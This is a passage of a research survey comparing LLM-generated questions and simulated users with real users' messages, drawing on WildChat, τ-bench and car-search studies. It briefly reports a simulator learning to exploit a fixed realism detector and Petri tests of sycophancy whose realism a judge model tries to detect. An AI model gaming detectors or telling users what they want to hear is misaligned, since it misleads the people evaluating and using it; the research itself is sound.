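With the plain prompt, the models were given only the story, so the leaks came from their general knowledge. Adding important terms from the relevant documents to the prompt raised the flagged share from 6.84% to 10.16%. The library's generator is in a similar position because it is always given the record. If the record calls home delivery the "Housebound Reader Service", the generator will tend to ask how to join the Housebound Reader Service, while a patron asks whether somebody could bring books to her mother. An instruction not to mention the record, like the one Filice and colleagues give, would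 still allow the generator's question. A student trained on such questions gets little practice in connecting everyday words with the official name.

Leaked concepts were only a small part of why the models' queries behaved differently. Ma, Wanyan and colleagues found that deleting leaked concepts from a query hurt the search results more than deleting other words at random. But the proportion of a query's concepts flagged as leaked explained less than 2% of the variation in search scores across queries.

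### Search queries and messages to assistants

In the search comparisons, real users wrote less than the generator, but people write differently to an assistant, so this doesn't show that generated questions are always too long. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Image Geolocation* (2024), people used either a search engine or a language model to try to work out where a picture was taken. They typed an average of 4.2 words to the search engine and 6.1 to the model. Of their search queries, 17% ended in a question mark, compared with 73% of their messages to the model.

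In real use, messages to assistants can be much longer, partly because people paste in text to be edited or explained. *WILDCHAT* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the WildChat collection, compares the average length of users' messages in several datasets. The average was 20 tokens in Alpaca, where a model wrote the questions. It was 70 in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 296 in WildChat, both of which come from real users. These averages include later messages in a conversation as well as the first.

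The spread of lengths differs even more than the average. The standard deviation was 15 tokens in Alpaca and 1,609 in WildChat, more than five times WildChat's mean. A few very long messages must be raising that mean, so a typical WildChat message is probably far shorter than 296 tokens. *Search Arena* (2025) collected prompts from people using assistants that can search the web. These prompts averaged 57 words and included both brief queries and long, detailed requests.

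A developer therefore needs to know what kind of product the questions are for. A question box on the library's website would presumably receive fragments like the Warsaw students' questions, and an assistant that helps patrons with job applications would receive whole CVs. No single target length would suit both, and an average would hide the mixture that *Search Arena* found.

Generated questions also leave out some things that people send to assistants. A moderation tool flagged 6.05% of users' messages in WildChat, mostly for sexual content, and 3.08% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, but only 0.01% in Alpaca. Alpaca therefore has almost no examples for training an assistant to handle such requests. WildChat's share may be unusually high because it offered free, anonymous access to GPT models.

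Zhao and colleagues tested coverage by training a separate Llama model on the opening messages of each dataset and measuring how well it predicted those in the others. The model trained on WildChat came close to the best score on Alpaca, which suggests that people ask most of the kinds of question Alpaca contains. In a map of the messages by meaning, WildChat overlapped almost completely with the other datasets and also covered additional areas. Much of the real data was therefore outside the generated set, although WildChat is about twenty times larger than Alpaca.

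### Broader than real traffic

A generated set of questions can cover more subjects than real people's questions do, or spread more evenly over them. In Warsaw, the three most common topics made up 59% of the students' questions and 37% of the generated ones.

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) found something similar for users of chat assistants. The researchers had a model list lasting facts about each user from their conversations, such as that the user programs in Java, and computed the average distance in meaning between users. A uniform sample of WildChat users scored 0.656, while three synthetic datasets scored 0.649, 0.689 and 0.706, so the real users were more varied than the synthetic users in only one dataset. The researchers explain that many WildChat users are alike, for example in talking only about coding.

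Filtering the users and then choosing 5,000 of them for variety raised the WildChat score to 0.737. So a developer who wants variety can find enough of it in a large log, but the selected users no longer represent everyone in the log. The scores also describe the users' attributes rather than their questions, and they depend on a model that made more mistakes with real conversations than with synthetic ones.

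In *RealityTest*, the human questions differed more from one another than the generated ones did, which appears to be the opposite result. But all the questions asked whether a chatbot was an AI, so the distances between them mainly reflect wording. Both results can be true if generators spread their questions too evenly across subjects and word the questions on each subject too similarly.

*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found a similar pattern in survey answers about how drone operators should handle people's data. The typical model-written answer mentioned four themes and the typical human answer one, but the model-written answers were more alike, with an average similarity of 0.535 compared with 0.347 for the human answers. Answers that list several themes are bound to overlap, so length may explain some of the similarity. Writing an answer is also a different task from writing a question.

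Some of the variety in real wording comes from differences between people. In *Understanding and Modeling Heterogeneous Search Behavior*, Abu Onq, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave 64 adults the same six search tasks and recorded the first query each of them wrote. Older participants wrote longer queries with more words of their own, while younger participants' queries were more alike. The researchers also had a model imitate each person. Its queries had an average similarity to the real ones of 0.11 when it was given no information about the person, 0.37 when it was given age, gender and language background, and 0.68 when an interview was added. However, the interviews may have included some of the wording, because participants had explained their choice of words in them, and a library is unlikely to have an interview with each of its patrons.

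### Why single questions can pass while the set fails

Readers often cannot tell a generated question from a real one. In *Automating Generation of Long-Form Queries*, Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2026) set out to generate search requests of two or three sentences. They grouped real short queries by topic and had two models each turn every group into a request. Each model then rewrote the other's version, and a person picked the best of the four. GPT-5 restyled 25 of the chosen requests to match those that people had written for a 2006 evaluation, which typically begin "The analyst is interested in". In a blind test, three annotators judged the restyled requests alongside 25 of the 2006 requests.

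The annotators, by majority vote, judged 11 of the 25 automated requests (44%) and 19 of the 25 human ones (76%) to be human. So they saw some difference, but with only 50 requests it falls just short of statistical significance. The test also favoured the generator, because the topics came from real queries, a person had chosen the best version and another model had copied the style of the originals.

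A request that sounds human may still express a need nobody had. The groups combined queries from different searches as if one person had made them all. One request asks what makes up a community, how science defines the word, what grassroots organisations are and what part communities play in nation-building. People had searched for each of these, but probably nobody wanted all of them at once. An annotator looking for signs of machine writing has no particular reason to object to such a request.

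A set of generated questions can also fail a realism test for a statistical reason, even when each question passes. Suppose the library's generator has learned to phrase questions exactly as patrons do but still writes five per record. About 5% of its questions then concern the ten popular records, compared with 50% of real ones. A judge who sees a single question about home delivery can only guess whether it is real without knowing how often patrons ask about it. Even a judge who knows the exact shares, and sees real and generated questions equally often, can be right at most ½(1 + TV) of the time, which is 77.5% for the total variation distance (TV) of 0.55 calculated earlier.

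A judge who sees 20 questions from the same set can instead count how many concern the popular records. The count will be about ten if the set is real and about one if it is generated. A judge who called a set real whenever the count was five or more would be right over 99% of the time. This works even though each generated question is as convincing as before, because the popular records come up too rarely in the generated set.

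## Simulated conversations compared with real ones

A patron's first message depends on what they need and how they write. Later messages also depend on the assistant's answers. If the assistant gives the wrong closing time, the patron may correct it, believe it, repeat the question or close the page. The user's message at turn t is a draw from

uₜ ~ P(u | need, u₁, a₁, …, uₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

where a₁ is the assistant's first answer. One possible outcome is no message at all, because the user has left.

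Small differences between simulated and real users can build up over a conversation. If a real library patron types "cant renew my book", the assistant may have to ask which book it is and what the screen shows. A simulated patron who gives the title and the error message at the start never gets those questions, so the rest of the conversation also differs. Some researchers let a simulated user hold a whole conversation, which includes this build-up. Others give the simulator the start of a real conversation and compare only its next message with the real one, which tests how it responds at that point without the build-up.

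### Real conversations simulated again

Liu and colleagues simulated whole conversations, starting from about 1,000 real ones in English from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M in which a user had spent at least four messages on one task. The real conversations cover 16 domains, including cybersecurity, mental health and job applications. A model summarised each task in under 20 words without personal details, and seven simulators then played the user on the same tasks, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant.

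One simulator was UserLM, which Naous and colleagues trained on real users' messages. The other six were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2 and Gemma 3, each used with two prompts, one to play "a human user" and one to play a persona matched to the task, such as an adult newly diagnosed with diabetes. The models were told that people make typos, avoid effort and reveal information gradually, but were asked not to overdo this.

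The comparison covered length, language, errors, intent, feedback, emotion, personal information and knowledge. The table shows some of the results. A higher vocabulary score means that a text goes longer before repeating words. The last two columns give the total variation distance from real users.

| User | Messages | Words per conversation | Vocabulary score | Error rate | Distance in feedback | Distance in personal information |
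|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 7.0 | 150 | 59 | 9.2 | 0 | 0 |
| UserLM | 7.4 | 90 | 21 | 10.8 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 3, generic | 4.3 | 309 | 113 | 2.0 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 3, matched persona | 5.2 | 412 | 120 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o-mini, generic | 7.0 | 418 | 112 | 2.1 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini, matched persona | 6.3 | 524 | 117 | 3.0 | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.2, generic | 5.0 | 659 | 153 | 9.9 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
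| GPT-5.2, matched persona | 7.0 | 2,102 | 130 | 6.5 | 0.27 | 0.92 |

Every prompted model used a more varied vocabulary than real people did. GPT-5.2 with the generic persona scored highest, at more than two and a half times the score for real people. UserLM scored too low, so the aim should be to match the real score rather than to maximise it.

UserLM's messages were short partly because Liu and colleagues, following its makers' advice, rejected any with fewer than 3 or more than 25 words. The messages averaged about 12 words, compared with 21 for real users, who sometimes write much more than 25. UserLM also had an advantage because its training data came from WildChat, which supplied some of the test conversations.

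Developers use personas to add variety, but matched personas also made the models write more and made the amount they revealed about themselves less like that of real users. A model told that it is a busy parent tends to mention this, even when a real parent might have no reason to.

GPT-5.2 with the generic persona made errors at almost the same rate as real users, but distributed them across conversations less realistically than UserLM did. It may have put a few mistakes in most conversations, whereas some real people write carefully and others hardly check their spelling.

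The simulated users also asked for different things. For job applications, real users mostly asked the chatbot to write or edit something, while users simulated by GPT-4o-mini asked how to improve a résumé. Real applicants also mentioned past clients and coworkers, whom the applicants simulated by UserLM left out. The task summaries had no such details, so a simulator would have had to invent them.

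Simulated users gave much more positive feedback than real ones. The real users had talked to other chatbots, many of them older, so they may have had less to praise. But UserLM also talked to GPT-4o-mini, and its feedback was close to that of real users, so a better assistant is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) found an even larger gap. In the study, 146 people and a set of simulated users planned trips, meals, gifts and courses of study with an assistant. The simulated users gave only positive feedback in 99.6% of conversations, compared with 25% for people, most of whom gave no feedback. Simulated users promised to follow the advice in 96% of conversations, compared with 14% for people. Neither the tasks nor the assistants were identical for the two groups, but that alone is unlikely to explain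 differences this large.

### Why agents succeed more often with simulated users

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent succeeds more often with simulated users than with people, as it should if simulated users are easier to help. It used τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. Normally a model plays the customer, and a program checks whether the agent left the company's database in the right state. The researchers had 451 people play the customers in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators, using GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time.

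One task was to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and took eight messages in total to finish the conversation. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the name and postcode in a full sentence, volunteered that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three messages. Across all tasks, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. About 15% of people's messages contained a polite expression such as "please", compared with 49% of GPT-4o's.

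Simulated and real users also behaved differently when something went wrong. In an airline task, the agent brought up the wrong booking, and the participant twice replied just "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o, simulating the user, apologised for not knowing which booking it needed, then told the agent to add three bags to a booking the agent had just described as a different trip. GPT-4o suggested a change of approach in 19% of its messages, compared with 8% for people. These figures come from searching all messages for particular words, so they don't measure how often a user was reacting to a mistake.

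Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators create an "easy mode" for agents. This is a plausible explanation, but they didn't change one behaviour at a time to see which ones affected success. The participants were also playing roles, so they could fail by misreading the assigned task even with a perfect agent, whereas a real customer knows what they want. The researchers used a model to remove conversations in which participants played their role poorly, and this may have removed some realistically careless ones.

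The measure of success is questionable too. Participants considered the task successful in 71% of the conversations that the program counted as failures. The 14-point difference between people and the most favourable simulator may therefore not accurately measure the difference in how many customers got what they wanted.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with human participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's retail tasks. Simulated users made the agent look better on moderately difficult tasks but worse on hard ones. They were least reliable as stand-ins for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Changing the model that played the user moved the agent's success rate by up to nine points.

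A lower success rate doesn't prove that a simulator is realistic either. In Zhou and colleagues' study, agents did worse with UserLM and three other specialised simulators than with people, apparently because the simulators had trouble following their instructions. UserLM, for example, sometimes introduced itself as a customer-service agent.

Naous and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 74.6% on programming and mathematics tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM did. They attribute the drop to UserLM's more realistic behaviour. But UserLM also conveyed only about 76% of the information in the tasks, compared with 85% for the GPT-4o user, and it often added requirements, such as a particular function name. Some of the failures may therefore have come from missing or changed requirements.

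### Disagreeing and leaving

At least one newer model pushes back more often than real users when it simulates them, although the heavy praise suggests that simulated users are too agreeable. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) gave simulators 1,777 WildChat conversations, each cut off just after the assistant had challenged or endorsed something the user believed, and had them write the user's next message. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. The main simulator, a GPT-6 model, pushed back after 27.1% of each.

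This simulator responded mainly to whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a belief, the simulator pushed back 16% of the time if the belief was correct and 58% if it was wrong. Real users pushed back 7% and 12% of the time. In one conversation, the user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant partly agreed. The real user repeated the argument, but the simulator refuted it, although it was playing the person who held that belief.

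A real library patron who wrongly thinks that reserved books can be renewed would probably be glad if the assistant agreed, but a simulated patron might correct both the assistant and itself. The model seems to use knowledge that the user lacks, as it does when it includes expert terms in search queries.

The pattern varies between models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 pushed back more after challenges than after endorsements, as people do, but too often after both. Models also produced Huang's labels for pushback and correctness, and there were no human labels based on the same definitions. With one alternative judge, the main difference between the GPT simulator and real users almost disappeared.

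People can also react by leaving. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) studied 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. A simulator continued a sample of the conversations from several points. Among customers who never bought, 25% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. The customer was weighing the purchase in 22% of the real messages and 40% of the simulated ones. The real customers were deciding whether to spend their own money, so the comparison avoids the main weakness of role play.

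Chen also reports that the simulator overstated interest much more for people who didn't buy than for those who did. Some of this difference would appear even with a perfect simulator, because the conversation so far doesn't fully reveal who will buy. A perfect simulator would reproduce the range of reactions among people with the same history, so on average it would overstate the interest of non-buyers and understate that of buyers. Chen's simulator overstated interest for both groups, so it was biased towards showing too much interest overall.

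When Chen told the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient, the overall error fell to a fifth, but the difference between the groups hardly changed. Chen takes this as a sign that prompting can't fix the problem. A well-calibrated simulator would also show a difference between the groups, so the instruction may have helped more than Chen suggests.

Training on real conversations seems to help a model learn when to end one. Naous and colleagues trained UserLM to write each user message from the conversation so far and a short description of the user's goal, and to write an end marker after the last answer. UserLM's F1 score for predicting where real conversations ended was 63.5, compared with between 1 and 15 for assistant models prompted to play the user.

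The training also made UserLM better at staying in role. In one test, the user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, tried to answer its own question about 61% of the time, compared with 6% for the larger UserLM model.

### User profiles and trained simulators

In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) tried to improve prompted simulators by giving them detailed descriptions of individual users. They collected 909 conversations in which a crowdworker and one of nine assistants worked on a mathematics problem or a document. A model then extracted a profile of each user from the conversation, including what they understood, how long their messages were and whether they used full sentences. GPT-4o played each user with and without the profile.

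In mathematics tutoring, people averaged 15.5 words per message, while GPT-4o simulating users averaged 89.5 without a profile and 23.5 with one. In document writing, people averaged 33 words, and GPT-4o averaged 124 without a profile and 58 with one. Profiles also made simulated conversations more useful for comparing assistants. The rank correlation between ratings based on simulated conversations and human ratings rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents.

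The most useful profile depended on the task. For tutoring, it described how the person interacted, such as how often they asked for clarification. For documents, a full profile worked best, including what the person wanted the document to be like. Describing only writing style had little effect on the correlations. This suggests that, at least for these two tasks, an assistant's ratings depend more on what users reveal and request than on their writing style.

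The simulators often failed to reproduce grammar mistakes and sentence fragments, and they followed instructions about interaction less well as profiles became more detailed. When Dou and colleagues gave GPT-4o a target range for message length in document writing, the average length was almost right, but as a side effect it sent 11.9 messages per conversation, compared with 6.9 for people.

Dou and colleagues took each profile from the conversation they were trying to simulate. The developers of a new library assistant couldn't do this, so the results are closer to an upper limit than to what the library could expect from invented patrons. As with search queries, ranking assistants correctly doesn't require realistic messages.

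Developers who have some real messages can include them in the prompt as examples, but this may not be enough to make simulated users realistic. *AutoSim* (2026) reports that a model prompted to act as a search user wrote 37.5 words per message, while real searchers wrote 12.8. It also tests instructions to be terse, repeated revisions of the prompt and real messages as examples. These changed the summary statistics, but a program shown a real and a simulated session could still pick the real one at least 85% of the time.

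Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, trained a successor to UserLM. They first trained it on real messages, then rewarded it for conveying the whole task and for writing messages that a detector misclassified as real. They retrained the detector every 25 steps because a simulator soon learned to exploit a fixed one.

In conversations of several messages, real users gave 56% of the details of their task in the first message, while two prompted models gave 70% to 77%. Real users used a median of 34 words per detail, the new simulator used 59, and prompted models used at least 77. Real users also often repeated themselves, and a third of their messages added nothing new. A filter that removed repetition within conversations could therefore make them less realistic.

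Gul and colleagues counted a conversation as valid if it conveyed the task, ended properly, avoided basic faults and was classified as human by at least one of three detectors. The new simulator's conversations were valid 46% of the time, compared with 14% for the best earlier simulator, 7% for a prompted GPT-5.6 model and 80% for real people. Requiring only one of three detectors is lenient, however, and a detector trained on the new simulator's output gave its conversations an average 9% probability of being real, compared with 96% for real conversations.

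Asking a language model to judge realism worked badly. When Gul and colleagues used a model's judgement as the reward for sounding natural, the simulator passed the detectors less often than one trained without that reward. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a model judge gave simulated users an average quality score of 0.85 and a human reference set 0.77. The scoring favoured long, cooperative exchanges, so a developer who filtered conversations this way might remove the most realistic ones.

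### What a student would rarely encounter

Most of these studies are about whether simulated users are good enough for testing assistants. Dou and colleagues leave their use in training to future work. Training experiments are needed to show whether a student model learns less from simulated users than from real ones, but the differences between the two suggest which situations would be rare in the student's training data.

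Some customer requests leave out necessary details, such as "cant renew my book", and a good answer asks for them. If a model writes fuller messages, the training data will contain fewer examples of asking for missing details, however good the developer's answers are. At the rates in Zhou and colleagues' study, 10,000 customer messages would include about 2,900 of three words or fewer if people wrote them and about 100 if GPT-4o did. A capable student model might still learn enough from 100.

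The student would also see few patrons who ignore its advice, repeat a request without explaining what was wrong, or accept a false answer. If simulated patrons reliably notice mistakes, the student gets more practice at admitting errors after a correction than at checking answers nobody has questioned. With the older, more agreeable simulators, it would see few corrections.

Even real logs don't show why a conversation ended. A patron who got the right answer and one who gave up both stop sending messages. If the library trained on the final answer in both cases, the student model would learn to imitate answers that made patrons give up. More realistic endings in simulated conversations would therefore help only if the library could also judge or rewrite the answers.

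These logs may also not represent the library's own patrons. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M come from free public chatbots, and studies of long conversations leave out much of what those logs contain. Gul and colleagues started with about 3.2 million WildChat conversations and kept about 199,000 after removing those with only one user message and other cleaning. Many library enquiries probably end after one answer too, and for those a simulator only has to get the patron's first message right.

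## Experiments on making generated questions more varied and realistic

A developer whose generated questions are too uniform or too polished can change who is supposed to be asking, how the questions are phrased, which model writes them, or what real material the model starts from. These changes fix different problems. For example, telling the model to write short fragments may correct the phrasing, but the library would still have too many questions about the map catalogue and none about laptop repairs.

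### Personas

The usual way to vary the imagined user is to put a persona in the prompt. *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) compared two sets of prompts that models had written for Persona Hub's invented people with two sets written by real people. The persona-based sets were less varied on all five measures. For example, their compression ratios (higher means more repetitive) were 2.84 and 3.20, compared with 2.47 and 2.58 for the human sets. The comparison doesn't include prompts generated without personas, so personas may still have helped, but not enough to match people.

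Kambhatla and colleagues also tested whether detailed personas increase variety more than short ones, though in answers rather than questions. Two large models answered 100 creative-writing prompts in the role of either a short persona, such as "a PR manager", or a detailed one, such as a PR manager with particular knowledge of press releases for influencers. The detailed personas did not make the answers meaningfully more varied than the short ones did. Limiting the length of the answers increased variety about as much as adding a persona, and more on some measures. The longer the writing prompt was, the more alike the answers from short and detailed personas tended to be. If the same holds for questions, a persona may have little effect in a library prompt that already contains a whole record and a page of instructions.

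Personas can also reword a question without changing what it asks. In *Demographically-Inspired Query Variants Using an LLM*, Alaofi, Ferro and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 rewrite 129 search queries for six invented people and eight groups, such as voice users and non-native speakers. For a curious child, GPT-4 rewrote "What to do if antibiotics cause nausea" as "How can I feel better if medicine for sickness makes me throw up?" The variants changed how search systems ranked against each other, so they are useful for testing. But they don't add new information needs, and the realism check was lenient. Annotators chose which of two personas was more likely to have written a variant, and "equally likely" counted as a success. A rewrite that didn't sound like a child could therefore pass, and nobody compared the rewrites with queries from real children.

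### The car-search study

The most thorough experiment on personas and phrasing is in *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety* (2026), by Ventirozos, Armitage and colleagues. They worked on a used-car search box with Autotrader UK, an online marketplace that wanted customers to type what they were looking for instead of setting filters. This requires a parser, a small model that turns "automatic Honda under £8,000" into a make, a gearbox and a maximum price. Training the parser requires many queries paired with the right filters.

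The researchers started with searches that real customers had made using filters. Six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then wrote a query to express each search, which produced 118,098 pairs of real filters and generated queries.

The researchers gave each model nine prompts. The plain prompt asked only for a faithful query. Seven others covered every combination of one or more additions: personality traits (an agreeable shopper makes polite requests), vague adjectives such as "decent", and a syntactic form such as a noun phrase, a fragment or a command. The syntax instructions followed the proportions in an older study of web searches, and each included two example queries. The ninth prompt described the population of a British postcode area.

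They trained a separate parser on the queries from each prompt, using the same number of examples, and tested it on 1,214 queries written by nine people. They also collected 15,304 queries that customers had typed into the live search box in one month. To measure how closely the generated queries matched these, they fitted a simple distribution to the embeddings of each set and added the KL divergences in both directions. A lower total means a closer match, but its size has no intuitive meaning.

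| Addition to the prompt | Parser F1 (out of 100) | Distance from live queries | Mean words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.98 | 902.2 | 15.3 |
| Syntax | 76.91 | 841.5 | 15.7 |
| Adjectives | 77.70 | 945.0 | 16.5 |
| Personality | 77.99 | 927.1 | 20.8 |
| Adjectives and syntax | 78.55 | 830.9 | 15.7 |
| Personality and syntax | 79.05 | 821.6 | 17.1 |
| Demographics | 79.19 | 894.1 | 18.9 |
| Personality and adjectives | 79.40 | 928.7 | 21.5 |
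| Personality, adjectives and syntax | 79.62 | 812.5 | 17.3 |

Every prompt with an addition scored higher than the plain prompt. On average, personality raised the score by 1.73 points, adjectives by 1.34 and syntax by 0.76, although the gains overlapped when the researchers combined them. A parser trained on an even mixture of all nine prompts scored 79.36, statistically tied with the best, so a developer who can't test each prompt could use several. The study had no control prompt with the same amount of irrelevant text, so the extra length may account for some of the gains.

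Syntax was the only addition to the prompt that made queries more like live ones in every comparison, but the effect was small. Words such as "under" and "within" appeared in 92% of the queries from the plain prompt, 88% of those from the syntax prompt and 17% of live ones. Across all nine prompts, the generated queries averaged 17.6 words, compared with 4.8 for live queries. Nearly half of the live queries had only one or two words, such as "BMW 330i", while fewer than 1% of the generated ones did.

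Much of this gap probably comes from the filters used to generate the queries. Counting only filters that the live search box supports, generated queries had to express 5.1 on average, whereas live queries expressed 2.4. Customers who use filters apparently set many of them, while customers who type often just name a car. Changing the instructions about phrasing cannot fit five requirements into a three-word query. The generated queries are therefore unrealistic partly because they ask for too many things, and starting with fewer filters would probably have made them more realistic than any of the nine prompts did.

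### Why realism hardly predicted the parser's score

The prompts whose queries were closest to live traffic did not reliably produce the best parsers. The rank correlation between distance from live traffic and F1 was −0.35, which could easily be chance with only nine prompts. The researchers never scored the parsers on live queries, so realism may still matter.

The test set contained 1,214 human queries, 87% of which came from annotators who had first read a short scenario about a shopper. These annotators wrote long messages, mostly in the first person. The full set averaged 14.3 words per query, and 59% of its queries used "I" or "my", compared with 5% of live queries. The personality instructions also made generated queries longer and more personal. Adding them to the plain prompt made its queries less like live traffic but more like the annotators' writing, and F1 rose by two points.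 F1 tended to be higher when the generated queries were closer to the scenario-based ones, with a correlation of −0.92 between F1 and distance. Training on queries that resembled the test set improved the scores, even though the test set didn't resemble live use.

The table may also overstate how well the parsers would work for customers. Annotators wrote 156 of the test queries without a scenario, and the parsers scored only 52 to 55 on these, compared with 80 to 83 on the rest. Some of that drop comes from uncertain labels, since annotators often disagreed about which filters fit these queries. But any of the parsers might handle the most common searches, which just name a make and model, and in that case more realistic training data would make little difference to those searches.

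### What the variety cost

The generated queries did not always match their filters. Ventirozos and colleagues found 927 out of 9,000 that no parser read perfectly in any of 30 training runs. Three models judged that 345 of these (37%) misrepresented the search. One of the researchers checked 100 cases and found 25 misrepresentations where the models had found 40, so the true share is probably closer to a quarter. These shares apply only to the hardest queries, and the error rate in the full dataset is unknown.

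The most common fault was leaving out a requirement. In other cases, a search for five doors became "3 or 5 doors", and a minimum price of £500 became "under £500". Gemini, given a persona from a postcode area, added "within 30 miles of Doncaster" to a search that had no location. The models flagged 28% of the hard queries from the personality prompt and 42% of those from the prompt with all three additions. The prompt with all three additions was also the closest to live traffic.

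Syntax instructions seem to cause this because noun phrases and fragments leave out the small words that express a requirement. "Honda Civic 40,000 miles" is a believable query, but it doesn't show whether the shopper wants more or fewer miles. If its paired answer specifies a maximum, the parser learns to guess. If the query omits the mileage but the answer still limits it, the parser learns to add limits that nobody asked for. In both cases, the question may be realistic but not match its answer. A developer can avoid this mismatch by writing the answer after the question, as most chat pipelines do, or by checking each query against its filters.

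The effect of the instructions also depended on the model. Adding syntax made Gemini's queries less repetitive, lowering their self-BLEU from 0.59 to 0.44. GPT-5.4's score barely changed, and a Qwen3 model's rose from 0.52 to 0.65.

### Generators trained on real prompts

Another option is to replace the assistant with a model that has learned from users' own messages, as UserLM did for whole conversations. In 2026, researchers in the Anthropic Fellows programme tried this for single messages. They paired real messages from WildChat with short descriptions of them and used the pairs to get base models to write a message from a description. They gave a 405-billion-parameter Llama model many pairs in its prompt, and fine-tuned a smaller Llama model on 200,000 pairs and a DeepSeek model on 20,000.

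These generators' messages were much harder to tell from real ones than those of Claude Haiku 4.5, an assistant model, even when Haiku's prompt also contained many examples. This fits the theory that assistant training narrows a model's output, though the models differ in other ways too. Every generator did worse than on WildChat when given descriptions of 45 coding requests that one of the researchers had made, and the Llama model that had only seen examples in its prompt did poorly.

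The researchers then gave that Llama model to Petri, a tool in which one model plays a user to test how another behaves. They ran ten conversations for each of five scenarios about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The model playing the user could write a description, have the Llama model turn it into several messages, and send one of them. A judge model then saw a test next to a real conversation and had to pick out the test. When it saw only the opening messages, it chose wrongly 47% of the time, compared with 23% when the tests were written without the Llama model. Random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time, so the judge could barely tell the openings from real ones.

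The whole conversations did not become more realistic. The judge's explanations mostly cited harmful situations and unnatural escalation. The judge also treated harmful situations in real conversations as suspicious, so its reliance on them may reflect bias, but it rarely mentioned escalation there. The test used only 25 real conversations for comparison, all about users in strange or vulnerable situations.

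The generator improved the phrasing, but the model playing the user still determined what to ask and what should happen next. A library using the same method would have to write the descriptions itself, and the mix of subjects in its questions would match the mix in those descriptions. It would also need real messages to train the generator on, and the messages in WildChat may not resemble those its patrons write. The researchers also tried training a generator to fool a detector, but they stopped because the training was unstable.

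### Rewriting real messages

If the library does have a log but can't train on it because it contains private details, a model could rewrite each message to remove those details and keep the rest. For example, "card 20418 wont renew, mum back in hospital" might become "card wont renew, relative is ill". Jiang, Araújo and colleagues call this approach *Generative Data Refinement* (2025). The model rewrites each real text to meet a requirement, such as containing no personal details, while changing as little as possible.

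Rewriting real messages could fix all three errors at once, because each new message keeps the subject and much of the wording of the original. Jiang and colleagues measured variety in 100,000 pairs of messages from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse, after a model had rewritten them to remove the abuse. The average overlap in two-word sequences between texts was 0.0038, compared with 0.0037 for the original messages and 0.012 for conversations that the same model wrote from a prompt. The test used forum posts, but the same method can be applied to requests to an assistant.

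To test privacy, Jiang and colleagues inserted 108 kinds of personal information into more than 20,000 artificial sentences. Rewriting removed 99% of it, while a commercial detection service found 53%. Even with 99% removed, 1,000 details would survive in a log containing 100,000 of them. Roughly a fifth of the numbers that the model changed were harmless, so the library might lose some book codes and opening times. Removing names doesn't make everyone anonymous, because a small town may have only one housebound patron who wants large-print books in Welsh. Jiang and colleagues leave for future work private facts that a reader could infer from context.

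In the worst case, rewriting a dataset takes about a third as much computation as training a model on it. The researchers reduced this by fine-tuning a small model on 10,000 examples, which then outperformed the large one. Removing abuse also means that the student model gets no practice in responding to it.

### Private generation from a log

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead of a model's judgement. Let D₁ and D₂ be two versions of the log that differ only in one patron's messages, and let A be the whole process of training a generator and producing questions. The process is ε-differentially private if, for every possible output,

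P(A(D₁)) / P(A(D₂)) ≤ e^ε

With a small ε, nobody can tell from the questions whether a particular patron was in the log. Developers usually achieve this by adding noise to each update while training the generator. Jiang and colleagues note that this method makes training slower and more expensive, and makes the model worse at recalling specific facts. The method also doesn't hide information that many people's messages contain.

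The definition implies that rare needs are the most likely to be lost. Suppose only one patron asked about braille, and without that patron's messages there would be a 1% chance that the generated set mentioned it. If ε is 1, including the messages can raise that chance to at most 2.7%. If twenty patrons asked, the bound would be e²⁰ times the original chance, which is no restriction. A private generator can therefore learn what most patrons want and how they write, but it can't reliably reproduce a need that only one of them had. The library's staff would know about many such needs and could add them by hand.

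### Templates from real queries

Real questions can also supply the form of a generated question while documents supply the content. In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) collected about 21.5 million queries from chat logs, search engines and forums. A small model replaced the specific parts with blanks to produce around 18 million templates, such as a request for free apps that convert [one file format] to [another]. A program then matched each web document with up to six templates that could be filled in and answered from that document. Another small model wrote the question and copied most of the answer from the document.

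This produced 1.08 billion questions from one large collection of documents, and no template accounted for more than 0.09% of them. In total, the questions used 4.3 million of the 18 million templates. Patel and colleagues found that the number of templates in use grew as the number of documents to the power 0.24, so ten times as many documents gave only 1.7 times as many templates.

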